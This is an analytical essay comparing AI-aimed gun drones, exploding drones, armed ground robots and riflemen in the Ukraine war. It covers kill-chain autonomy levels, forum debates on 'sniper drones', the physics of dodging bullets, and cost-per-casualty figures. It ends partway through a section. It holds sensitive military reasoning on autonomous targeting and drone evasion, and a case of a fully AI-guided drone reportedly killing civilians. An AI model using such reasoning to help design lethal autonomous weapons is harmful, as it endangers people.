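# AI-Armed Gun Drones, Exploding Drones and Human Soldiers: Which Will Shoot Better, and When

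## The claim and the weapons it compares

Armies have begun to put guns on unmanned machines. In Ukraine, small drones have fired assault rifles at Russian infantry, and robot vehicles have guarded road junctions with machine guns. A soldier usually steers them by remote control. In forum posts from 2020 and 2024, writers on AI and war predicted that guns that AI aims, and eventually fires, will outperform soldiers with rifles within years or a few decades.

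Many people would dispute that, for unrelated reasons. Some think a gun is the wrong weapon for a drone. OM Defense Systems, a Ukrainian company, built a rifle-carrying drone at the request of the country's special services, who tested it and then went back to dropping munitions, according to a company representative quoted in *Ukraine Showcases Armed Drone Carrying Assault Rifle at Eurosatory 2026* (Khomenko, 2026). Others think shooting is only a small part of a soldier's job. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander in chief, accepts that robots already take people off the front line but holds that current technology cannot replace them at scale. *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026 but drones can’t replace infantry* (Atlantic Council, 2026) endorses his judgement.

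About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Part of their case concerns error, and better machines might resolve that concern. Their objection about who is responsible for a killing would still apply to a machine that never missed.

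### The four weapons

The soldier with a rifle is the baseline for comparison. A soldier carries the weapon and its ammunition on foot, finds an enemy by eye or ear, and shoots. None of this needs a radio link, and the same person can shoot again a second later or hold fire. *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), from the US research organisation RAND, points out that infantry can also climb, jump and wade past obstacles that still stop machines. Soldiers are limited mostly by fatigue, fear, unsteady aim and, above all, exposure to attack. RAND describes a front where the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the line. A soldier may survive many firefights there, but Ukraine struggles to replace those who are killed. Soldiers also fire many rounds as suppression, to keep an enemy in cover and unable to shoot back, without expecting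 to hit anyone.

A gun drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a firearm and is meant to return and be reused. The pilot flies it close to the target and fires by remote control. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s largest FPV drone makes history with first-ever assault rifle combat use* (2024) reports that Ukraine claimed the first combat use of an assault rifle from such a drone in November 2024. The aircraft was the Queen of Hornets, which can lift about 9.5 kilograms. Its advantage over an exploding drone is that it can fire, return and reload, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine confirms first combat kill using grenade-launching drone*.

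Shooting accurately from it is harder. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone pilots turned a captured AK and a hard-drive magnet* (2026) summarises a video that Ukraine's Presidential Brigade published in August 2026 about flying the same model with a captured rifle. On the first flights the swinging weapon made the aircraft nearly uncontrollable. The pilots adapted, but Joker, the callsign of the pilot who had the idea, said that the gun scared Russian soldiers more than it hit them, and that they "ran pretty fast". The crew confirmed at least one kill in one deployment, but by then it was also trying grenade launchers, and Joker did not make clear which weapon was responsible. The brigade was rather modest about the results, even though the video was its own publicity. The results are weak evidence for or against the forecast because people did the aiming.

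An exploding drone destroys itself when it attacks. Soldiers and journalists also call it a suicide, kamikaze or one-way attack drone. *One way attack* (Gettinger, 2023) explains that most designs are loitering munitions, which circle over an area until an operator or the drone's own sensors find a target, while others fly to a fixed location. A loitering munition the size of a model aircraft costs about $50,000 and carries a few kilograms of explosive up to 50 kilometres, according to Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What's Next?* The most common exploding drone in Ukraine is the smaller FPV ("first-person view") drone, which a pilot flies while watching through its camera. Ukrainian companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, and the country's forces used more than 200,000 a month on average, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

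Each attack destroys the drone, whether or not it hits the target. The bigger weakness is the link to the pilot. Most FPV drones need an unbroken line of sight for their radio signal, which keeps the pilot within about a dozen miles and usually much closer, as The War Zone's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* describes. Hills and buildings block the signal, jamming can drown it out with radio noise, and an enemy can trace it back to the pilot. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. Others carry terminal guidance, software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight to a target the pilot has already chosen, so losing the signal near the ground matters less.

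The last of the four is the ground robot, an uncrewed land vehicle on wheels, tracks or legs. Some ground robots carry explosives and blow themselves up, but this comparison covers only those that carry guns. The best-documented case is the Droid TW 12.7, a Ukrainian robot with a machine gun, which defended a road junction for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) cites a spokesperson for Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, who said the operator sat some 10 kilometres away. The robot drove forward each day to watch for Russian movement and lay down suppressive fire, then pulled back under cover each evening, according to the unit's commander in Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*.

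A ground robot can survive its attack, and its operator survives even if the robot doesn't. It can carry a much heavier gun than a small aircraft can. But it can only cross terrain that wheels or tracks can handle, and like the drone, it depends on a link to its operator. RAND notes that a cable defeats jamming but reduces the robot's range, and that blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it.

Armies also mix these weapons. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators killed five Russian infiltrators near Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine, using three aerial drones and two ground robots with large-calibre machine guns. No Ukrainian infantry took part. Such an account is hard to count as evidence for one weapon over another, because the operators used them together.

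### What "outperform" could mean

People who argue about the forecast often mean different things by "shoot better". The narrowest meaning is hitting more often per shot. This is the easiest to measure on a range, and it is where a steady mount and a fast computer should help most. But it measures only part of what guns do in war, because it leaves out suppression. The Droid's fire at the junction was useful if it kept Russian soldiers in a ditch, even without hitting any of them.

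A buyer would care more about cost per enemy put out of action. As a rough sum:

cost per enemy = (ammunition used + chance of losing the machine × its price) ÷ chance that the attack succeeds

An exploding drone is lost in every attack, and its price already includes the explosive. A gun drone uses a little ammunition and risks the aircraft. If both succeed equally often and the ammunition costs next to nothing, a gun drone at ten times the price is cheaper per successful attack only if it survives more than nine attacks in ten. If it also hits less often, as the special services' return to dropped munitions might suggest, it must survive even more often. This calculation leaves out the operators, and RAND observes that remote control does not greatly reduce their number. It also doesn't fully capture the loss of a soldier, which an army does not count only in money.

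In its widest sense, the claim covers an infantry soldier's whole job. A drone can watch a trench and strike it at once, but it cannot occupy a crossroads, guard a supply route or control a piece of ground, according to a commentary from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy.

If every round the Droid fired had hit the person its operator aimed at, it would easily have beaten any rifleman on hits per shot. But it still needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. And if a few Russian soldiers had slipped past it into the nearest town, Ukraine would have needed soldiers to clear and hold the buildings, the task the Atlantic Council singles out as one robots cannot do.

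The Droid is also evidence against the view that uncrewed machines never hold ground, since it guarded a crossroads for six weeks. Ihor Shmyryov, who heads a ground-robot department, told CEPA, a Washington think tank, that "Robots can perform patrols and hold positions". So the widest sense is probably a matter of degree. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, whose corps ran the Droid, has forecast that units that make real use of ground robots could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026 and perhaps 80% fewer some day, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. That is a commander's hope for his own programme, but it can be checked.

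### One engagement, step by step

Much of the argument over AI depends on which part of an attack the software performs. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* splits an attack on an unplanned target into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), which soldiers call the kill chain. Air force staffs designed this sequence for aircraft and command centres, so this report uses plainer names for the steps in one shot at one person: find, identify, decide, aim, fire and assess.

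Picture a ground robot watching a lane at dusk when something warm moves in the hedge.

1. **Find.** A sensor picks up the movement. A person can notice it on a screen, or software can flag it.
2. **Identify.** Is it a deer, a farmer, a friendly soldier or an enemy? The doctrine asks first whether a contact is friend, foe or neutral, then what type it is, and then, where possible, what it intends. Target recognition is software that does some of this: it finds objects in a sensor image and assigns them to classes such as "truck" or "person". Intent is much harder to read off an image.
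3. **Decide.** This is the engagement decision, the decision to use force against this target at this moment. The doctrine places most of the checking here, including the law of war, the rules of engagement, the list of things nobody may strike and the likely harm to bystanders, and it requires approval before anyone goes further. It warns that this can be the slowest step. A machine can carry it out only in a thin sense, by firing whenever conditions that someone wrote down or trained into it hold.
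4. **Aim.** A person can point the gun. Fire control, meaning sensors and a computer that work out where and when the gun must fire in order to hit, can do it instead.
5. **Fire.** Mechanically trivial for either.
6. **Assess.** Someone, or some software, looks to see whether the target is down and whether to shoot again.

A rifleman goes through all these steps in a few seconds and can go back a step at any point. Under the doctrine, if the target disappears behind a wall, the crew likewise goes back to identifying it, and possibly to finding it again.

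In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling" it. The division falls within step three of the list above, and the usual terms for human involvement follow from it. Under remote control, a person does nearly everything through the machine's camera. With a human in the loop, software may find, track and aim, but a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon, or simply an autonomous weapon, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

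| Step | Remote control | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person | Either | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Either, person confirms | Machine | Machine |
| Decide | Person | Person | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
| Aim | Person | Usually machine | Machine | Machine |
| Fire | Person | Either, after approval | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
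| Assess | Person | Either | Either | Either |

Most of the weapons described so far belong in the first column of the table. For the last column, *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) relays a *New York Times* investigation of an exploding drone that flew at propane tanks at a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The drone struck a wall first and killed three civilians. Experts told the newspaper that the system was experimental.

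The columns describe how people use a weapon at least as much as how they built it. The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, can complete the whole sequence by itself, and Anduril has advertised it with an operator "on the loop". Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* uses the case to argue that a weapon is autonomous partly because people choose to let it act alone.

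The terms are unclear in other ways too. Under the US definitions, a person who selects a specific group of targets still counts as in the loop, even if the weapon then picks among them. According to Scientific American, some people use the phrase more broadly, for an operator who programs in a description of the target and lets the weapon go. The magazine reports that many others, including Lucy Suchman, a sociologist at Lancaster University, take it to mean that a person must verify the target by eye and be able to call off the strike. Writers at War on the Rocks, a US defence magazine, would drop the "loop" terms because they wrongly suggest continuous oversight. In 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive that contains the US definitions.

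Full autonomy is older than any of these drones. Landmines have needed nobody to fire them since the American Civil War. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person at the trigger, has been on ships since 1980, and in the 2000s Samsung developed a sentry gun for South Korea's border with the North. Exploding drones also started out autonomous. In the early 1970s the Pentagon's research agency began work on a cheap one that would dive on enemy radars, and Gettinger quotes the Air Force general who defended the idea to Congress in 1975, "We don't want a man in the loop." That programme never produced a working weapon, but Israel's Harpy, which hunts radars in the same way, reached the market at the end of the 1980s. Radars emit a strong signal that few other things give off. Soldiers don't emit such a signal, so guns that pick out individual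 soldiers weren't possible until software could interpret camera images.

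## The case that AI-aimed guns will beat soldiers with rifles

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, made an early version of the case in a 2020 forum post. He listed technologies that might matter in a conventional war around 2040, including the "aimbot", a gun that aims and fires by itself. Gamers use the word for cheating software that aims on the player's behalf. Kokotajlo warned that he would probably delete a third of the list if he became an expert.

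The simplest aimbot is an infantry rifle with a camera and a computer attached. The soldier points it at the enemy, and the rifle fires when the computer calculates that the bullet would hit. The US military was testing such rifles in 2020. Kokotajlo also imagined a gun that could move its own barrel. One soldier could hold it out from behind a wall while another picked targets on a screen, or they could set it on a tripod and let it operate by itself.

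### Winning a firefight from behind a wall

Kokotajlo starts from the fact that soldiers fire most of their bullets to suppress the enemy. An enemy behind cover is hard to hit, so each side sprays bullets in the other's general direction. The side that pins the other down can then send people around the flank or close enough to throw grenades. But soldiers usually have to put their heads up to shoot, and incoming fire makes them very reluctant to do that.

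Soldiers with a self-aiming gun could keep shooting without putting their heads up. They would also use far less ammunition, because the gun could stay silent until someone looked around a corner, then fire one round before that person understood what was there. Kokotajlo thought that a force facing such guns would lose a few people before it realised what was happening, and would be pinned almost at once, even if it had more soldiers and fired first. It might stay pinned after the gun had gone, because its soldiers could only check by looking out. If both sides had such guns, he added, the fight would be much fairer.

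Jim Storr, a retired army officer who taught at Britain's staff college, wrote in 2009 that small arms put relatively few enemies out of action and matter mostly because they suppress the enemy (Storr 2021, *Suppression*). A typical rifle in a clamp groups its shots within about 40 mm at 100 metres, while a reasonably well-trained soldier on a range manages about 100 mm. A perfectly steady mount would therefore shrink the group by a factor of two and a half, which hardly matters against a person-sized target. These figures suggest that a machine would gain most from something other than steadiness.

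Soldiers lose most of their accuracy once they leave the range. Storr reports that a soldier's ability to hit a target drops roughly tenfold in a field exercise that involves moving and choosing cover, tenfold again when an enemy shoots back, and further still if that enemy has machine guns or tanks. A machine that doesn't tire or flinch might avoid much of this hundredfold loss, which seems a better reason to expect machines to win than the precision of their aim. It probably wouldn't avoid all of the loss, since some must come from targets that hide and move, which a computer also has to find.

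Storr's work gives weaker support to the claim that self-aiming guns would save ammunition. He writes that a bullet suppresses someone if it passes within about a metre. Three to five such rounds in as many seconds will pin an enemy down, and one every three seconds will keep him there. At that rate, pinning one person for a minute takes fewer than 25 rounds, none of which has to hit. Training could also achieve much of the saving. In one trial, a section of riflemen who had received a little coaching kept a simulated target suppressed over twenty times longer with the same amount of ammunition. A self-aiming gun would save a lot of ammunition compared with soldiers who spray bullets, but much less compared with soldiers who have practised suppression. Riflemen still have to expose themselves to shoot, however much they practise.

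If a soldier picks each target on a screen, the gun can react only as fast as that soldier. To hit a face the instant it appears, the gun has to identify the person and decide whether to shoot by itself, from a glimpse. So the most frightening version of Kokotajlo's gun has a human on the loop at most. A remotely fired gun with a human in the loop still protects its user, but someone could probably risk a quick look at it.

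Kokotajlo acknowledged some countermeasures. Soldiers could look around corners with a mirror or a phone. They might also carry printed shapes that confuse the gun's image recognition, at least until the other side patched its software.

He was less sure about what would carry the gun. He expected "battle bots" to be much cheaper than soldiers and have no morale problems, but to lack initiative and suffer more when they lost contact with their commanders. He considered both gun drones and exploding drones but didn't know which would become more common, and noted that exploding drones were ahead at the time. He also suggested small wheeled gun robots, one of which might be worth ten drones in a fight and cost as much as three. He thought fitting the technology to a soldier's rifle might be more efficient than building a standalone turret. His argument for AI aiming therefore doesn't require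 replacing soldiers, since an army could accept it and buy them better rifles.

### The sniper drone

RussellThor (2024), a user of the forum LessWrong, went much further in *Drone Wars Endgame*, describing an army made entirely of autonomous flying machines. Small drones would scout, others would carry missiles, and large ones would haul fuel and ammunition. A "sniper drone" would attack soldiers. RussellThor intended it to be "more efficient than using suicide drones against soldiers", and thought it might make exploding drones unnecessary.

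The sniper drone would be a fairly large battery-powered aircraft with a rifle. It would fly fast and erratically at a height of about 1,000 metres, stop for half a second at a random moment, fire one aimed shot and move off. If the technology could be made to work, it would use guided bullets, which steer themselves in flight. Thor also expected a drone army to need fewer supplies, because it would have no soldiers to feed and its drones would fire only when they were very likely to hit.

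Richard Horvath, one of the commenters, argued that an exploding drone is just a cheap missile and a scouting drone just a cheap helicopter, so infantry had gained new equipment but had not been replaced. Thor answered that "front line infantryman carrying rifles will soon be obsolete", followed by infantry in vehicles, but didn't say how soon. Thor expected any soldiers left near the front to spend nearly all their time underground or in heavily armoured units, coordinating the machines.

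A machine with a rifle, a good sight and a stabilised mount will cost more than an exploding drone, so the claim about efficiency depends on the machine surviving. Thor used a calculation to argue that enemy gunners can't easily shoot it down.

### How hard would it be to hit?

Thor assumed a bullet travelling at 1,200 metres per second and a drone 1 kilometre away, flying at 200 km/h (about 56 metres per second). The bullet needs

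1,000 m ÷ 1,200 m/s ≈ 0.83 seconds

to arrive. In that time the drone covers about 46 metres, which Thor rounded to 50, and so "it can't be effectively targeted".

But a shooter doesn't aim at where the drone is. Anyone who shoots at flying birds aims ahead of them, and a computer can do the same much more precisely. If the drone flies straight at a steady speed, those 46 metres are entirely predictable and give it no protection. What protects it is the distance it can put between itself and the predicted point by changing course after the shot:

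distance from predicted point = ½ × acceleration × time²

In a comment on *Drone Wars Endgame*, a user called Roko put the thrust of current drones at about twice their weight. A drone that stays at the same height needs part of that thrust to hold itself up, so it can accelerate sideways at √(2² − 1²) ≈ 1.7 g at most. Over 0.83 seconds, this moves the drone about 6 metres from where the shooter expected it.

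Roko thought even this was generous. A drone has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, so Roko suggested an acceleration of 1 g after a delay of a few hundred milliseconds. Thor assumed a drone that could reach 200 km/h in one second, which takes about 5.7 g. The table shows the result of each assumption, using a delay of 0.3 seconds for Roko's.

| Assumption | Sideways acceleration | Distance from predicted point, shot from 1 km | Shot from 500 m |
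|---|---|---|---|
| Thor's drone, 0 to 200 km/h in one second | 5.7 g | 19 m | 5 m |
| Thrust twice the weight, constant height | 1.7 g | 6 m | 1.5 m |
| Roko's realistic case, after a 0.3-second delay | 1 g | 1.4 m | less than 0.1 m |

A single bullet would still usually miss at 1 kilometre, so Thor is right about a lone rifleman. But the margin is 6 metres or less instead of 50, so a burst has to cover an area about sixty times smaller. At half the distance the drone loses three-quarters of its protection, or nearly all of it in Roko's case. Real bullets slow down in flight, which favours the drone. If the bullet took 1.2 seconds to arrive, the 6 metres would double.

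The half-second stop is worse for the drone. If a gun fired the moment the drone stopped, the bullet would arrive a third of a second after the drone set off again. Even accelerating at 1.7 g, the drone would have moved less than a metre by then. A person couldn't detect the stop quickly enough to fire at that moment, but a radar and a computer might.

Most anti-aircraft guns fire bursts rather than single bullets. Yair Halberstadt, another commenter, gave the Navy's Phalanx as an example. He estimated that a drone 1 kilometre away could dodge by perhaps half a metre, using a lot of energy, and that firing five bullets instead of one would make up for the dodge. His estimate implies that the drone accelerates at about 0.15 g, which seems too low for an aircraft with thrust to spare. The real distance is probably between his half metre and the 6 metres given above.

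Roko had a stronger answer, the 25 mm and 30 mm airburst shell, which explodes near its target and throws out fragments, so a near miss may be enough. Thor accepted that an advanced gun system could destroy sniper drones, but replied that such a gun would count as armour and that other drones would attack it with missiles that cost less than the gun. That may well be true, but it is a large concession, because sniper drones could then hunt soldiers only where other weapons had already removed the guns that protect them.

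Thor has since moved further towards Halberstadt's view. A December 2025 update to *Drone Wars Endgame* accepts that guns could work against drones if the radars that guide them are placed further back, especially in defence and over open ground.

### Can an aircraft carry the rifle?

Roko's other objection was about weight. A powerful sniper rifle such as the .50-calibre Barrett weighs 15 kg, and Roko estimated that a drone able to carry it would itself weigh at least 35 kg. To reach 50 metres per second within half a second, that 50 kg machine would have to accelerate at 10 g, five times what its thrust allows.

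Roko slightly misread the proposal. Thor gave the drone half a second to hover and shoot, and a full second to reach top speed. Roko's objection still holds, because the required 5.7 g is about three times the sideways acceleration available to a drone whose thrust is twice its weight. A light racing drone might manage it, but one carrying a heavy rifle probably won't.

Thor never specified a Barrett, and a lighter rifle would help. The Queen of Hornets can carry an assault rifle, but Roko's sniper rifle would be too heavy. Lighter weapons have a shorter range, though, and a drone that has to come within a few hundred metres of its target is in the right-hand column of the table, or worse.

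A commenter called Lalartu wrote that sniper drones were nowhere near practical use and might not be viable at all. Lalartu also distrusted lessons from Ukraine, because both sides there have weak air forces. Lalartu compared drawing such lessons to watching two armies fight with bayonets after running out of ammunition, and deciding to equip your own soldiers with swords.

Thor asked why a flying platform couldn't compensate for recoil that had been precisely measured beforehand, and argued that a guided bullet with a better than even chance of hitting would be worth paying for. Thor has a point, since nothing in physics rules out a steady shot from a drone. But Lalartu's doubt was about practice, and there the evidence favours Lalartu. The Queen of Hornets pilots had more success scaring soldiers than hitting them, and Thor conceded in an update that sniper drones have not caught on yet.

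Another commenter, Meme Marine, argued that every added ability makes a drone heavier, which sharply raises its cost. Thor answered that the cost should be compared with that of a soldier. This reasonably defends the claim that riflemen will become obsolete, because an army might pay a great deal for a machine that spares a life. But Thor had also promised a cheaper way to attack soldiers than exploding drones, and the cost of a soldier is irrelevant to that comparison.

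### Smaller and cheaper than a soldier

Carl Feynman commented in the same thread that, throughout history, the smallest possible fighting unit has been one soldier, because nothing smaller could carry a human level of intelligence. Once that intelligence fits in something smaller than a person, armies can build smaller units. He expected huge consequences on the ground but much less change in the air war at high altitude, where shooting down aircraft still takes large missiles and radars.

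A landmine is much smaller than a soldier, but it can't search for targets or decide not to explode, so it isn't really a counterexample to his claim. The bigger difficulty for this case is that guns can't shrink nearly as much as computers can. A rifle has to be heavy enough to survive firing, and whatever carries it has to absorb the recoil. An explosive charge has no recoil, so if the goal is very small units, exploding drones can get closer to it than gun drones can.

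Noah Smith, an American economics writer, reaches a similar conclusion based on cost. He first made the argument in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, an essay for the news site Quartz that he dates to 2013. In his telling, infantry with guns took over the battlefield because they were cheap. A farmer with two weeks' training could shoot a horse archer who had trained all his life. Smith expected autonomous drones to replace infantry in the same way once they became "cheaper than infantry at any scale". At the time he had guns, or something like them, in mind, and he imagined swarms of "heavily armed quadrotor drones" driving gunmen out of buildings and jungles.

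He returned to the subject in *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), predicting that human infantry would become obsolete "due to their sheer expense". In a footnote to the full text, which Asia Times reprinted, he reasons that a soldier costs an army more as lifetime earnings rise and as society values each life more. Both rise as an economy grows, while machines tend to get cheaper. This is the most durable part of his argument because it doesn't depend on any particular drone.

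In *All non-drone militaries are obsolete* (2026), Smith added prices from an interview with Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company, The Fourth Law, makes autonomy software for Ukrainian drones. Azhnyuk put an FPV drone at $400 to $500, an artillery shell at about $4,000 and a tank at perhaps $5 million. He also described a laser that takes around three seconds to shoot down a drone and costs about $3 million, as much as 6,000 drones. Azhnyuk has a commercial interest in drones, but his drone prices are in line with other reports. Smith concluded that the drone is "an incredibly cheap smart bullet" and that the age of the infantryman is ending, although he granted that armies still need people to hold ground.

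Smith compares the cost of drones with that of shells, tanks and lasers, but not soldiers. Readers are left to assume that infantry would compare just as badly, which may be right. A proper comparison would include how many drones it takes to put one soldier out of action and what the pilots cost. Smith expects AI to replace most of the pilots, but Thor is less sure. In the December 2025 update, Thor questions whether an onboard computer will ever fully replace the fibre-optic cable, since the processor will still be expensive and a human could do the job.

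Smith's "smart bullet" is also an exploding drone. An ordinary bullet is far cheaper than a $400 drone, as he noted in 2025 when he predicted that very fast guns would be the first defence against drone swarms. Most of the cost of a rifleman is the soldier rather than the ammunition. Smith's reasoning could therefore favour a reusable machine that fires ordinary bullets, but his evidence comes almost entirely from exploding drones.

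### Self-aiming guns already in use

The best current evidence for AI aiming comes from shooting at drones. Kokotajlo predicted in 2020 that aimbots would "help enormously" with this, and human marksmen have struggled to do it. Azhnyuk told Smith that a soldier's main weapon against an FPV drone is a shotgun. Azhnyuk had heard of one Russian who shot down about seven drones before the next one hit him, but he expected the average soldier to die.

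Ukraine now uses automatic guns for part of this work. *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian air force announced the turrets' first successes in October 2026. President Zelensky had said earlier that Ukraine had installed twelve of them where jet-powered drones were most active, including around Kyiv. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Puts AI-Guided Machine-Gun Turret on Helicopter to Hunt Russian Shaheds* describes the Khyzhak, a remote-controlled, helicopter-mounted machine gun that uses AI to track long-range exploding drones.

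These guns show that software can aim a real gun in combat, at targets that give a person very little time to aim. A few years ago, this part of the case rested on analogies with video games. The guns also fit the bullet calculation, because a long-range drone is fast but usually flies a fairly steady course, so a computer can aim ahead of it. Guns like these would also threaten Thor's sniper drone. They provide little evidence about shooting at people, because a drone shows up against an empty sky, whereas an infantryman may be in a ditch, behind a hedge, or in a house where a family may also be sheltering.

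On the ground, armed machines are becoming common faster than self-aiming ones. Livingstone's *‘We don’t have infantry’* (2026) describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* (2026) relays a Russian claim that Ukraine sent 28 armed ground robots into one attack, some with automatic grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and some built to blow themselves up. The number may be wrong, since it comes from the side under attack. Even if it is right, it is evidence that armies want armed robots, not that AI aimed any of the weapons.

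Still, Kokotajlo's argument looks strongest on the ground. In 2024 the commenter anithite told Thor that ground machines carry more, last longer and make better use of cover than flying ones, and Thor leaned the same way in a later update. Roko's objections about thrust don't apply to a gun on wheels. Such a gun also doesn't need perfect aim or full autonomy to give its side the advantage Kokotajlo cared about most, because the person firing it is somewhere else. The Droid already had that advantage with a human operator. Better aim would save ammunition and trips back to reload. To pin soldiers down as completely as Kokotajlo imagined, the gun would also have to recognise a half-hidden person in a fraction of a second and fire without human approval.

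## The case that exploding drones make guns unnecessary

Noah Smith's "smart bullet" was a drone that blows itself up, and many people would conclude that such drones make guns unnecessary. A rifle sends a small piece of metal from a soldier to an enemy a few hundred metres away. A drone can fly that distance itself. If it carries a rifle, it has to lift a barrel, a mount and spare ammunition to hit a target it could have reached by flying on.

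An exploding drone has no recoil to control and doesn't need to save battery for the journey home. It can also change course until the moment it hits. Thor's sniper drone was hard to shoot because it could move while the bullet was in the air, but the pilot of an exploding drone can follow a moving target as long as he can see it. An exploding drone also doesn't have to be aimed as accurately, because a bullet that passes half a metre from a soldier frightens him, while a small explosive charge at that distance will probably wound or kill him.

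Cover is an even stronger reason to prefer exploding drones. Kokotajlo's self-aiming gun would pin soldiers behind a wall, but someone would still have to go round the wall or throw a grenade over it. An exploding drone can fly over it. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable can also go indoors without losing their signal. An interviewee in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, described them searching corridors, stairwells and basements, leaving soldiers no respite underground. If so, one cheap drone can do the jobs of both the machine gun and the grenade.

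### What the drones have done in Ukraine

The main evidence for this view is the share of casualties that drones cause. AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026) reports that Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, put it at 70 to 80% on both sides, far ahead of guns, tanks, artillery and mines. Molloy and the Kyiv Independent both give about 80%. ArmyInform's *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (2026) reports that Ukraine's commander in chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, credited drones in February 2026 with up to 60% of "fire damage". That phrase presumably covers equipment and positions as well as people.

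Ukraine claimed that its drones caused 302,000 Russian casualties between January and late October 2026, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones, counted 20,002 Russian soldiers hit in November, up from 13,468 in September. Novaya Gazeta Europe mentions that drones were quickly making a Ukrainian sniper's skills obsolete.

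These totals come from one side in the war. Ukrainian units also earn points for each verified strike and can spend them on equipment, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026). Verification makes it harder to invent hits, but a drone films its own attacks and a rifleman usually doesn't, so Ukraine's records probably undercount hits by guns. The percentages also combine exploding drones with drones that drop munitions and fly home, and that distinction matters a great deal for the argument about guns.

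### How often one drone succeeds

Drones can cause most casualties even if most drones fail, provided an army has enough of them. The most detailed account of individual flights is *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months of 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and recorded the following results.

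| Result of the flight | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| Drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| Drone hit the target but didn't explode | about 10% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down | about 3% |
| Another drone's signal interfered | at least 3% |
| Everything else, including crashes and flat batteries | about 10% |

The last row is the remainder, assuming the other categories don't overlap. The table also leaves out flights that never began. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them on the ground. Few had night cameras, and a Ukrainian winter night lasts 14 hours. When Jajcay included missions that the team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming, the success rate fell to between 20 and 30%.

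He was more critical of what the hits achieved. Most of the team's flights went to targets that a mortar or a dropped munition had already struck. Fewer than one in ten did something only an FPV drone could do. Each flight used about $500 of equipment, while a mortar shell cost less than $100. The drone took about 15 minutes to arrive in good conditions, and a good mortar crew needed less than five. He couldn't remember any target outside mortar range.

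This is a serious case against the FPV drone, but it offers little support for the gun drone. Jajcay recommended that NATO armies buy more mortars and, for the few jobs that need precision, better loitering munitions, both of which use explosives.

His team may not have been typical, because results vary widely between crews. An average Ukrainian strike crew put 3.14 Russian soldiers out of action a month, while crews in the Unmanned Systems Forces averaged 15.2 and crews in that branch's best brigade averaged 30.6, according to Militarnyi's *“10 Russians per month” Proposed as New Standard*. Better equipment or busier parts of the front may explain some of the tenfold gap, but the rest suggests that skill matters at least as much with FPV drones as with rifles.

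Bad weather is also still a problem for exploding drones. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that the Unmanned Systems Forces' daily count of soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November 2026, when Russia attacked under fog. Fog would hamper a gun drone in the same way, since its pilot also has to see the target.

### What a casualty costs

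Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, told The Economist that killing one Russian soldier costs $878 in equipment (Mazurenko, 2026, *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says*). He later told Reuters that the average for the past year was $918 (RBC-Ukraine, 2026, *Ukraine's drone chief reveals how much it costs*). Ukraine's Mission Control system, which records the cost of strikes, gave a much higher figure for June, $3,032 for each soldier hit (Euromaidan Press, *$3,032 to kill a soldier on whom Russia spends $65,000*). An officer in the Khartiia unit had earlier estimated up to $5,000 (dev.ua).

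Much of the gap could be real. Brovdi's crews are several times more productive than average, and his $878 covers only equipment. If they used only $500 FPV drones, 57% of attacks would have to put a soldier out of action to reach that figure. This is well above Jajcay's 43%, but Brovdi's crews also drop cheap munitions from reusable drones.

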